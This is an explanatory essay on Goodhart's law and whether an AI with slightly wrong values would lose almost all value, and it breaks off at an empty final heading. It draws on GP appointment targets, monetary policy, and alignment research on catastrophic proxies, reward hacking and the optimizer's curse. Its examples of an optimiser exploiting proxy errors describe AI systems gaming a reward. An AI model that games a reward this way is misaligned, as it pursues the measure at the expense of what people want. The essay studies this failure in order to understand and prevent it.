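# Goodhart's Law and Whether Nearly Right Values Lose Everything

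## What the claim says, and the terms needed to judge it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to track once they use it to guide their decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 with the money supply in mind. People now apply it wherever a number stands in for something harder to measure, such as test scores for education or citations for good research. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, people use the law to support the much stronger claim that a powerful AI whose values were only slightly wrong would produce a future with almost no value in it. The law implies this claim only with several further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

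An ordinary case shows how the law works. In the early 2000s the English health service set its family doctors (GPs) a target, with a financial incentive, that patients should be able to get an appointment within 48 hours. By 2005, according to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times*, data from the practices showed that 99.9% of patients could do so, but only 74% of patients reported seeing a doctor that quickly. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since some patients may have preferred to wait longer, and the practices' data were unreliable. Neither figure captures the trouble patients had booking more than three days ahead after some practices kept back advance slots to hit the target.

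The government wanted patients to be able to book ahead as well as get quick appointments, as the health minister John Hutton told Parliament in 2004 (Hansard, 2004). It eventually dropped the target as too inflexible. Its written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners*, also reports that the share of people who wanted an appointment within two days and got one fell between 2008–09 and 2009–10, while the target was still in force.

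The 2026/27 contract for English practices contains a successor, a target for same-day urgent appointments. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the score is the number of same-day appointments in the category "general consultation acute" divided by all appointments in that category. This leaves out patients who never got an appointment, and a practice could raise its score by moving its slower appointments into another category.

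### From monetary policy to a general rule

Goodhart met the problem as an adviser at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he worked on an equation to estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, interest rates would be enough to control it. The new regime began in 1971. Over the next two years bank lending and broad money (which includes deposits that pay interest) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the equation had broken down within a couple of years of its estimation. He attributed much of the failure to the change of regime itself, which had encouraged banks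 to compete for deposits by offering much better rates.

The equation for a narrower measure of money held up through the same years. Such equations became unreliable in most other developed countries, but the one that failed worst was almost always for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. This is the best evidence here because it compares measures within the same country and period, though central banks did not choose their indicators at random. Britain had a second such experience after 1979, when the Thatcher government made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its strategy. Broad money surged, but national income in cash terms did not keep pace.

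Goodhart turned the first episode into what he calls a jocular footnote, for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the original wording, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it in order to control something. Goodhart's 1997 version is harsher and omits "tend to". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity may be genuine rather than a spurious correlation. It depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and control changes those institutions.

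The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the spread of auditing through British universities, where she thought it had become self-perpetuating and was endangering the work it audited. Her wording leaves out statistics and government, which is presumably why it spread.

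Neither formulation covers whether harm follows, or how much. A measure can become unreliable while what it is meant to measure improves. More patients may well have seen a GP quickly in 2005 than before the target existed, even if the 99.9% figure was false.

### Terms and notation

The *true objective*, U, is what someone wants, represented as a function that gives each outcome x a value U(x). The *proxy*, V, is the measure or learned function that a person or machine optimises instead. For the GPs, V was the share of patients who could get an appointment within 48 hours. U would have to cover booking ahead, the quality of the consultation and much else, and nobody has ever written it down. People use proxies because the true objective usually hasn't been written down.

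The *gap* is the difference between V and U. Researchers disagree about how to measure it, and the choice of measure matters because a proxy can match the true objective on nearly every familiar outcome but differ greatly from it on a few strange ones. Whether those strange outcomes matter depends partly on the *feasible set*, the outcomes that resources and physical limits allow.

It also depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly a process selects outcomes for a high proxy score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a regulator who cannot observe U picks a threshold c and permits only outcomes with V(x) ≥ c, so raising c raises the pressure. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. They sort these effects into four variants, according to whether the cause is noise, extreme conditions,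 the regulator's own intervention or another agent's manipulation. *Overoptimisation* is a narrower term for optimising the proxy past the point where U starts to fall.

That leaves the size of the loss, which needs something to compare with. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper of 2026, separates two baselines. Write b for the best attainable outcome by the true objective, p for the outcome that the proxy selects, and s for the starting point. Then:

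- loss against the best = U(b) − U(p)
- loss against the start = U(s) − U(p)

Neth calls loss relative to the best outcome "ideal proxy loss" (also called regret) and loss relative to the starting point "actual proxy loss". Ideal proxy loss can never be negative, but actual proxy loss is negative when optimising the proxy leads to a better outcome than doing nothing.

One of Neth's examples shows the difference. Suppose that only happiness h and beauty k matter, that U = h + k, and that limited resources require 2ʰ + 2ᵏ ≤ 20, where neither quantity can be negative. The best attainable outcome has both at about 3.32, so U(b) is about 6.64. Now let the proxy be happiness alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. Maximising it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so U(p) is about 4.25. The loss against the best outcome is therefore about 2.4, whatever the starting point.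 The loss against the starting point varies. Maximising the proxy lowers U by about 1.75 if h = k = 3 at the start, where U is 6, but raises it by about 0.25 if h = k = 2, where U is 4.

In the second case, starting from h = k = 2, an optimiser could first raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which raises U from 4 to 6. The resources then run out, and further increases in happiness reduce beauty until U falls to 4.25. Overoptimisation can therefore lose most of an available gain even when optimising the proxy still improves on the status quo, and comparing only the start and the end would miss this loss.

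Claims about "almost no value" also need a zero point. Decision theorists normally treat a utility function as fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that it represents the same preferences if you multiply it by any positive number and add any constant. Comparisons between losses stay the same under these changes, but "ninety per cent of the value" has no fixed meaning until someone has said which outcome counts as worth nothing.

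### Yudkowsky's claim

The strong claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for many years the most prominent pessimist about AI. In his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, he claimed that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.

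Yudkowsky supported this mainly with examples in which one component of human value is missing and the rest remains. In the first, a mind has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. In the second, a mind has everything except the valuing of subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether this case was possible. In the third, a mind cares about feelings of discovery and love but not about whether anyone has discovered or loved anything.

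Yudkowsky argued that intelligence alone would not make a mind get bored as humans do. He expected most goal-seeking systems to explore only as much as efficiency required, then exploit the best option they had found indefinitely. On this view, the human taste for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution, and a mind that lacks it has no reason to acquire it.

The claim has limits, some of which tend to drop out when people repeat it.

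- It does not make every error fatal. Yudkowsky wrote that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, and in the same breath that not every one would.
- It does not require the future to look human. He was quite happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, so long as its values descended from human ones.
- It contains no estimate of how often a real attempt to give an AI human values would leave out boredom or consciousness.
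- It is a conclusion without a full argument. By his own account the defence ran through about three quarters of what he had written on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and he left it there.

The examples also concern the total omission of something important. The boredom example doesn't show what would happen if a mind valued novelty five per cent less than people do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, credits Katja Grace with the point that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. He also quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky claims that if one starts from an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and mutates it, the value of the resulting future "falls off rapidly". That claim is about small errors in general, so it needs separate support.

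Yudkowsky was claiming an almost complete loss relative to the best attainable future. That could be compatible with an improvement on the present, because if the best attainable future is vast, a thousandth of it might still be worth far more than the world as it stands. His own examples would not be improvements, since he would rate a universe of endless repetition, or one with nobody in it, at close to zero in absolute terms. But someone could accept that a slightly wrong AI would forfeit most of what was possible without accepting that it would leave things worse than they are now.

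### Carlsmith's definition

Yudkowsky never quite specified how intensely an agent would have to optimise for the wrong values to produce a bad future. Carlsmith understood the lesson people draw from Yudkowsky to be about extreme optimisation, and in 2024 he included that condition in his definition of *value fragility*. The definition concerns two agents, A and B, whose values on reflection differ slightly. An agent's values on reflection are those it would endorse after some idealised process of thinking them through. Value fragility is the claim that, by default, a future "optimized very intensely" for A's values will be quite low in value by B's.

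This changes more than the intensity. The definition gives humans no special place, so it also applies to two people, or to an AI considering a future run by humans. The verdict is also milder, "quite low" value rather than Yudkowsky's almost nothing. And the relation need not run both ways. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would highly value the future of an agent that wants as many as possible, but the second agent would not highly value the future of the first. Carlsmith also suggested a version that leaves out reflection and compares any two slightly different value systems. In the notation above, with V as A's values and U as B's, it predicts that U(p) will be low if V differs even slightly from U and the optimisation is intense.

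Carlsmith separated this from a second idea, that agents with slightly different psychologies would end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either idea can be true without the other. A wide range of people might converge on the same values if they thought for long enough, even if any small difference that remained would lead to wildly different places. Or reflection might leave everyone with slightly different values, but one person's best future would still look pretty good to the next. Only the two ideas together imply that most people should dread each other's utopias. Carlsmith's best guess was that the second idea, at least in its extreme form, is false, and that small variations on one person would often arrive at the same values.

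The flaw in an AI system's current values may differ in size from the flaw in the values it finally acts on, because reflection might shrink it first, though it might not. Value fragility concerns only what happens once the system starts optimising. The usual argument for it is that a proxy and the true objective diverge when the search is wide enough, but Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight.

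### The questions in order

Judging the claim, or a particular proxy, requires answering five questions. Their order matters because each answer narrows the next. For a particular proxy, the later questions can sometimes be skipped, for example when the worst possible loss is too small for its likelihood to matter.

1. How close is the proxy to the true objective, and by what measure? "Slightly wrong" could mean a small average error, a high correlation, or agreement about which outcomes are better than which, and a proxy can pass one of these tests and fail another.
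2. How does it fail? Noise in a measurement calls for a different remedy from a patient list that somebody has reclassified to hit a target.
3. How much is lost, and against which baseline? The happiness-and-beauty example gave a loss and a gain from the same proxy.
4. How likely are errors of the damaging kind? Yudkowsky described what a mind without boredom would do. Whether training an AI on human behaviour and human judgements tends to produce such a mind is an empirical matter.
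5. How hard will anyone, or anything, optimise the proxy? Carlsmith's definition assumes very intense optimisation, and people who build and use such systems may have some choice about that.

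## Choosing a measure of how close the proxy is

Whether a proxy is close to the true objective depends on whether we measure the size of its largest error or how often errors occur. A limit on the largest error guarantees a small loss, but developers can test only how often errors occur, and a limit on that does not guarantee a small loss.

### Close everywhere

Suppose the proxy is never off by more than some amount ε, so that |V(x) − U(x)| ≤ ε for every outcome x in the feasible set. As before, b is the best attainable outcome and p is the outcome that maximises V. Then:

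- U(p) ≥ V(p) − ε, because V is at most ε too high at p
- V(p) ≥ V(b), because p maximises V
- V(b) ≥ U(b) − ε, because V is at most ε too low at b

Together these give U(p) ≥ U(b) − 2ε, so p is at most 2ε worse than the best outcome. If U runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy is within 0.05 of U everywhere, maximising the proxy lowers U by at most 0.1 compared with the best outcome. This holds no matter how powerful the optimiser is or how many outcomes it can reach. p is also at most 2ε worse than the starting point, since it scores at least as high under V.

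The bound is only useful if ε is small compared with the range of U. If all attainable outcomes differ in U by at most 0.1, a guarantee of losing at most 0.1 rules none of them out. V must also be on the same scale as U before comparing them, because rescaling V changes the gap but not which outcome an optimiser picks.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. The dialogue concerns Yudkowsky's claim that an AI which perfectly learned and maximised the ratings people give it would kill them. One speaker accepted that a reward model learned from such ratings would be wrong in places, but didn't see why small errors in a predictable direction would be lethal. The other replied that small errors would be fine if they were small everywhere. On this view, human ratings fail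 that condition because in many situations they are far from what people want.

The first speaker offered a counterexample. At twenty, the speaker had tried to maximise the number of pages read per day, and had drifted towards lighter, faster books. The example fits the 2ε bound, because the page count was never within a small ε everywhere: light books scored far above what they were worth to this reader. It does show that a proxy can break down in ordinary cases, although the word "generalisation" might suggest remote or strange ones.

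Yudkowsky's examples fit the bound too. A mind without boredom would put endless repetition of one experience near the top of its scale, while people would put it near the bottom, so the gap at that outcome is almost the whole scale. His example of mutating a 1000-byte specification of happiness involves a change that is small in bytes but might enormously change the value given to some outcomes. Saying that an AI's values are "slightly wrong" could therefore mean that the error is small in the description or that it is small in the values given to outcomes.

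The condition is also stronger than necessary, because the derivation only uses the fact that V is not much too high at p and not much too low at b. A proxy can be very wrong about outcomes that it and the true objective both rate as terrible, because an optimiser has no reason to choose them. The dialogue mentions this exception, with the caveat that it depends on the environment and on how capable the optimiser is.

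In practice, p could be anywhere, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to rule out a large overestimate at every feasible outcome, including those nobody has thought of. New technology also keeps making more outcomes feasible. Testing the proxy on a sample of outcomes does not limit how large its error can be on the others.

### Close almost everywhere

A sample can show that V and U rarely disagree. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, worked out how much safety that buys. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then deploy it to optimise the world. Two versions of the model use a test of how often the values disagree. (A third gives the agent all the right concerns and lets it trade them off at the wrong rates.)

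Their definition of an optimiser is deliberately broad. It is any process that takes a target V, a starting probability distribution over outcomes and a level of optimising power k, and returns a new distribution. Four conditions apply:

- With k = 0, the distribution stays as it was.
- The expected value of V never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that V exceeds any level short of its maximum tends to 1.
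- As k grows without limit, the expected value of V tends to its maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent when V has upper and lower bounds, as it does in all their results. The Boltzmann optimiser is one example. It makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its starting probability times e^(kV(x)), which shifts probability smoothly towards outcomes that score well.

A proxy V is *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all outcomes some chance, the expected value of U ends up at or below η as k grows. If η is the lowest value that U takes, the proxy is called *catastrophic*. This definition is demanding, because a proxy that meets the condition for most optimisers but not all does not count.

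The simplest version has a finite set of N outcomes, with values between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best imaginable). V passes the test if it differs from U on at most a fraction β of the outcomes. Suppose that U is below 1 everywhere (no outcome is perfect) and is not constant. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy can then pass the test if and only if β ≥ 1/N, so a single disagreement is enough. In their proof, they set V equal to U except at the worst outcome, which they give the value 1, making it the unique maximum of V.

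One example is a railway junction. Two trains approach it, and an AI system controls two switches, each of which can make one train turn. People want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they collide.

| Setting of the switches | True objective U | Catastrophic proxy V |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
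| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right in three cases out of four. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the expected value of U is 0.5. Under the Boltzmann formula it falls to about 0.26 at k = 10, where the chance of a collision is 70%, and to 0.006 at k = 50.

A disagreement in one case out of four is easy to find. But twenty switches have more than a million settings, and 100,000 random tests would have only about a 9% chance of hitting one particular bad setting. A railway engineer would instead start with the settings that make trains collide, but this only works for disasters that somebody can list in advance.

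The result is less bleak if people regard some outcomes as perfect. If m outcomes have U = 1 and U takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test only if β ≥ (m + 1)/N. The proxy has to mark down all m perfect outcomes as well as mark up the worst one. If it left one of them at 1, that outcome would tie for the maximum, and some optimiser would choose it. But this improvement comes largely from the strict definition of a catastrophic proxy. A proxy that marks up only the worst outcome would still lead to disaster under any optimiser that broke the tie in favour of that outcome.

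### The thin spike

A world with a finite list of outcomes and exact agreement on most of them is rather artificial. Cross and colleagues' second version replaces the list with an n-dimensional cube with coordinates from 0 to 1. The coordinates could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both U and V are continuous, and both reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The test now allows small errors everywhere. V passes if the probability that it differs from U by more than a tolerance α is less than β, for outcomes drawn from some sampling distribution with a density.

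For every U and every α and β above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes this test, so no version of the test is strict enough to rule out all such proxies. The proof builds one in steps.

1. Start with U and flatten its extremes slightly, so that it stays a little above 0 and a little below 1. The change is at most α/2, so it does not count as a disagreement.
2. Find a worst outcome w, where U(w) = 0. Within a small distance δ of w, raise the function into a cone that reaches 1 exactly at w.
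3. Add a second cone somewhere else that goes down to 0. It does no harm, and is there only because V has to cover the whole range.
4. Shrink δ until the chance of sampling a point inside either cone is less than β. V now passes.

Because V reaches 1 only at w, any optimiser eventually concentrates all its probability in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of w. U is continuous, so it is close to 0 throughout that neighbourhood, and its expected value tends to 0.

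This does not conflict with the 2ε bound, because the gap at w is 1, the full height of the scale. The test measures how often V is badly wrong, and the spike makes V as wrong as possible on a set that almost never comes up.

Targeted testing offers limited protection. If U has a single worst outcome, w, and the researchers always test it, no proxy that passes can be fully catastrophic. But Cross and colleagues point out that η-catastrophic proxies remain for every η above 0, because the proxy's spike can be right next to w.

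They also describe the proxy in their proof as "not particularly natural", and expect that with a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned. The proof places the spike by hand exactly where it does the most harm and leaves the rest of the function almost unchanged. It gives no reason why training would produce such a proxy. The theorem shows that some proxies that pass the test are catastrophic, but not how common they are. This limits how much it supports value fragility, which is a claim about what happens by default.

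The spike's location is probably less reassuring than its shape, though. An accidental peak in V could do damage without sitting on the worst outcome. If it rose above every other value of V, an optimiser would go to it wherever it was, and people would get whatever that outcome was worth. In a world described by the positions of atoms, most arrangements are worth very little. So the argument for calling the construction unnatural has to rest mainly on the idea that a realistic error would not rise so steeply in so small a region.

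### How much smoothness helps

Limiting how fast the gap changes is one way to make that idea precise. The following derivation adds to Cross and colleagues' results and is not in their paper.

The distance between two outcomes is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Suppose the gap V − U changes by at most L per unit of distance and the researchers sample uniformly from the cube. Let M be the largest size the gap reaches, and let z be a point where it reaches that size.

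- Moving away from z by a distance r reduces the size of the gap by at most Lr. The gap therefore exceeds α everywhere within a distance (M − α)/L of z.
- The points of the cube within a distance r of z fill a volume of at least rⁿ. The minimum occurs when z is in a corner.
- If V passes the test, this volume is at most β. So (M − α)/L ≤ β^(1/n), which gives M ≤ α + Lβ^(1/n).

In one dimension, smoothness solves the problem because the largest gap, M, is at most α + Lβ. Suppose α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and L = 1. This value of L means that the gap can go from zero to full scale only across the whole width of the world. Then M ≤ 0.011, and by the 2ε bound the loss is at most 0.022.

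In 100 dimensions, 0.001^(1/100) is about 0.93, so the limit on the largest gap is about 0.94. Twice that is more than the whole scale, so the 2ε bound no longer excludes anything. Stricter testing barely changes this. With β at one in a billion, the limit is still about 0.82, and reducing it to 0.1 would require a β of around 10⁻¹⁰⁵.

In a 100-dimensional cube, a region that starts in one corner and extends 93% of the way along every axis contains only about a thousandth of the volume. An error filling that region can be wide and gradual in every direction, yet a random sample will almost never find it. The word "spike" is therefore misleading in high dimensions, because a dangerous error need not be steep.

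The formula gives only the largest gap that smoothness allows, so it doesn't show that training is likely to produce large errors. The gap may also depend on far fewer dimensions than the world has. If it depends on only three, the exponent becomes 1/3 and the limit on the largest gap in the example falls to 0.11. Relying on smoothness requires evidence that the errors vary in only a few ways, which a low error rate on random samples doesn't provide.

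### Close in ranking

An optimiser that simply picks the highest-scoring outcome uses only how V ranks outcomes. This suggests ignoring the scores themselves and asking whether V and U rank outcomes the same way.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, took this approach for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They compare *policies*, rules for what the system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it. A proxy V and a true reward function U are *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises V and lowers U. If no such pair of policies exists, they are *unhackable*, and raising V never lowers U.

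One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the proxy counts all rooms equally but the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, no reversal is possible. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, though the first is worth 2.5 to the owner and the second is worth 3.

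These examples use a finite list of policies, and any such list has some non-trivial unhackable proxy if at least two of its policies behave differently. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the robot can choose any policy, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, and this remains true even among policies that score nearly as well as possible under the proxy.

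This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. We can picture the policies as filling a solid region, with each reward function as a constant slope across it. If the uphill directions of two reward functions differ at all, some step goes up one slope and down the other.

For the same reason, a proxy can be hackable without causing a large loss. Suppose cleaning each of the three rooms is worth 1 to the owner, and the proxy is right except that it values the kitchen at 1.01. Compare a plan that cleans the attic for certain with one that cleans the kitchen with probability 0.995. The kitchen plan scores higher under the proxy (about 1.005 against 1) but is worth less to the owner (0.995 against 1). The proxy is therefore hackable, but choosing the kitchen plan lowers the value to the owner by only 0.005, and a robot that fully maximises the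 proxy cleans all three rooms and loses nothing.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts harmless reversals, in which behaviour that scores badly under the proxy would actually be very good. Their example is a dishwashing agent that could, in principle, solve climate change, but is very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting a reversal only when the true values differ by more than some threshold, or weighting it by the chance that it would come up in training. The theorem is good evidence that we shouldn't expect a learned reward function to be perfectly safe to optimise, but it isn't evidence about how much would be lost by optimising one.

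*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that does track the loss. It starts from the observation that the ordinary numerical distance between reward functions can be entirely misleading. Multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number, and then by the negative of that number instead, gives two functions that are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward function by a million moves it a long way without changing the ranking.

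Their measure therefore standardises both reward functions before comparing them. It first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as a bonus for entering a state that an equal charge on leaving cancels. It then scales both functions to the same size and takes the distance d between them. Their main result limits the loss from above and below. Whenever V ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, the fall in U from switching from A to B is at most

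C × (highest U − lowest U) × d

for some constant C. There is also always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, at least when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a version of the measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, against 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

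This is the best general way so far to measure closeness, but the constant C depends on the environment, and for some versions of the measure it has to grow with the number of states. In a world with a million outcomes, one full-height spike hardly changes a distance that adds up squared differences, although it can cause the loss of everything. The theorem still holds because C is then very large. Calculating d also requires knowing U. The researchers knew U because they had generated it, but people who resort to a proxy usually don't know it.

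### Whether there is a true objective to measure from

All of these measures need a U. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a series on AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues that people don't have one. People are physical systems, and inferring preferences from a physical system requires choosing a model of it. Several models may fit the same facts but yield different preferences, and in Steiner's view no single one is the right one. Even complete knowledge of a person's brain would therefore leave room for different conclusions about what that person wants.

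Steiner's rival models can rank outcomes differently, and a change of scale doesn't affect rankings. So it doesn't help that the true objective need only be specified up to a change of scale, as Neth says to reassure people who doubt that value has a unique measure.

On Steiner's account, we can only compare inferred values with other inferred values. An argument that a proxy diverges from the true objective under pressure then becomes an argument that different readings of human preferences diverge from each other. This changes little in everyday cases. When the 48-hour target led practices to hold back advance appointments, that was a failure on any sensible reading of what patients wanted. The objection matters for the strange outcomes that the argument for value fragility depends on.

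Suppose two acceptable readings of human values differ by D at some outcome. Any proxy must then differ from at least one of them by at least D/2 there. If the readings differ by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, every proxy is off by at least 0.4 according to one of them, however much data or training went into it. For that reading, the 2ε bound can guarantee at best that no more than 0.8 is lost, which is close to useless.

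Steiner's remedy is to avoid such outcomes. He thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down in states where models of our preferences disagree, and he sees no indescribable paradise hidden there. If an AI confined itself to outcomes on which the readings nearly agree, the bound would apply again within that smaller set. One reader of the post objected that the future always differs from the past, especially if AI systems are to invent new technology, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. That seems right, so this kind of caution could sacrifice a lot or be impossible to apply consistently.

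Steiner also thinks the objection makes the task easier, since an AI would only have to end up somewhere within a "fuzzy blob" of values that someone could reasonably attribute to people, rather than hit one tiny target. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Alice asks for a flurgle but isn't sure whether that means a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a 50-year-old blue whale, and Bob hands her a petunia. The example is a good reply to Steiner because it shows that not knowing which of several things one wants is different from being satisfied with any of them.

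Whether the reply works depends on whether there is a fact about what Alice wants. If there is, Bob may well have got it wrong. He can't have missed a fact that doesn't exist, but it doesn't follow that any object would do. Steiner accepts this, and wants an AI to learn how people would like others to interpret them and to use those wishes to settle conflicts between interpretations. Because the wishes also need interpreting, the procedure refers to itself. Steiner grants this and considers it acceptable, though he doesn't work out how to carry out the procedure.

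## Identifying how the proxy fails: the four variants of Goodhart's law

Random tests can show how often a proxy is wrong, but the damage depends on which outcome an optimiser chooses and why the proxy is wrong there. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished four ways a proxy can fail. He illustrated each with basketball, where height and ability are correlated.

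| Variant | What goes wrong | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the true objective | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
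| Adversarial | People with other goals manipulate the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better statistics can correct for the seven-footer, but not for the player who lies.

### Regressional failure

Suppose that V = U + X, where X is random error, independent of U. An option can score well because U is high or because X is high, and usually both contribute. Choosing the highest scores therefore selects for error too. If U and X both follow bell curves and X averages zero, the expected true value of an option with score v is

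E[U | V = v] = m + (v − m) × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X))

Here m is the average of U, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls each score back towards the average.

Let m be 0, the variance of U be 1 and the variance of the error be 0.25. The correlation between U and V is then 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, and the shrinkage factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8. An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6.

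In this model, each extra point of V adds 0.8 to the expected value of U, so selecting harder never makes the expected outcome worse. The highest score among 1,000 options averages about 3.62, and the option with that score is worth about 2.90. The best option is worth about 3.24. Someone who expected the option to be worth its score would get 0.72 less than expected, but only 0.34 less than the best option offers, which is roughly a tenth of the attainable gain over an average option.

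Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's overestimate, which averages zero.

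In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, and with ten options it averages 1.54. Choosing the option with the highest estimate loses nothing here, because all the options are equally good. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment, meaning the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, is 0.54. The chance of choosing the best option is then 73%, compared with a third for a random choice. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the average disappointment, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.) Disappointment is therefore a poor guide to how much is lost by choosing this way. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where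 he says that the decisions may be fine even though the forecast of their value is too optimistic.

Online experiments are a current example. A company tests many changes on random groups of users and launches those with the best measured effects, so the launched changes tend to look better than they are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shrinks each estimate by an amount that depends on the experiment. In simulations and evaluations at Meta, the method reduced this bias more than existing methods did.

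Regressional failure can be recognized when chosen options keep falling short of their forecasts, but options with higher scores still turn out better than options with lower ones. A second measurement with independent error will reveal the shortfall. Garrabrant suggests using one proxy to choose and another to estimate the choice's value, as machine-learning researchers do when they set aside data for testing.

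### When the correction fails

Noise can cause bad decisions when some estimates are much noisier than others. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad options will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

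Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates. Suppose that, under the prior, options are worth $0 on average, with a standard deviation of $20. A noisy estimate of $100 then shrinks to about $4, while a precise estimate of $12 hardly changes, so the option with the lower original estimate becomes the better choice.

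But it does so only because it uses the right noise levels. Someone who believed that all ten estimates had a standard deviation of $2 would shrink the $100 to about $99 and choose the bad option. Yudkowsky expected a search over a very wide space to find such flaws in the prior or the variance estimates, just as it finds flaws in the original scores.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that, in general, a Bayesian estimate deserves trust only under *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the model includes. An agent that is a small part of the world it models has little reason to expect this. The Bayesian calculation is also often too large to carry out.

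In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the regressional problem. Without realizability, an agent can repeatedly overestimate value without ever properly correcting its estimates. He thought it more useful to require calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down. But calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection at extreme values that the agent has rarely met. The *AISC team report* (2023) adds that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have much data about true value.

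### Whether noise alone counts as Goodhart's law

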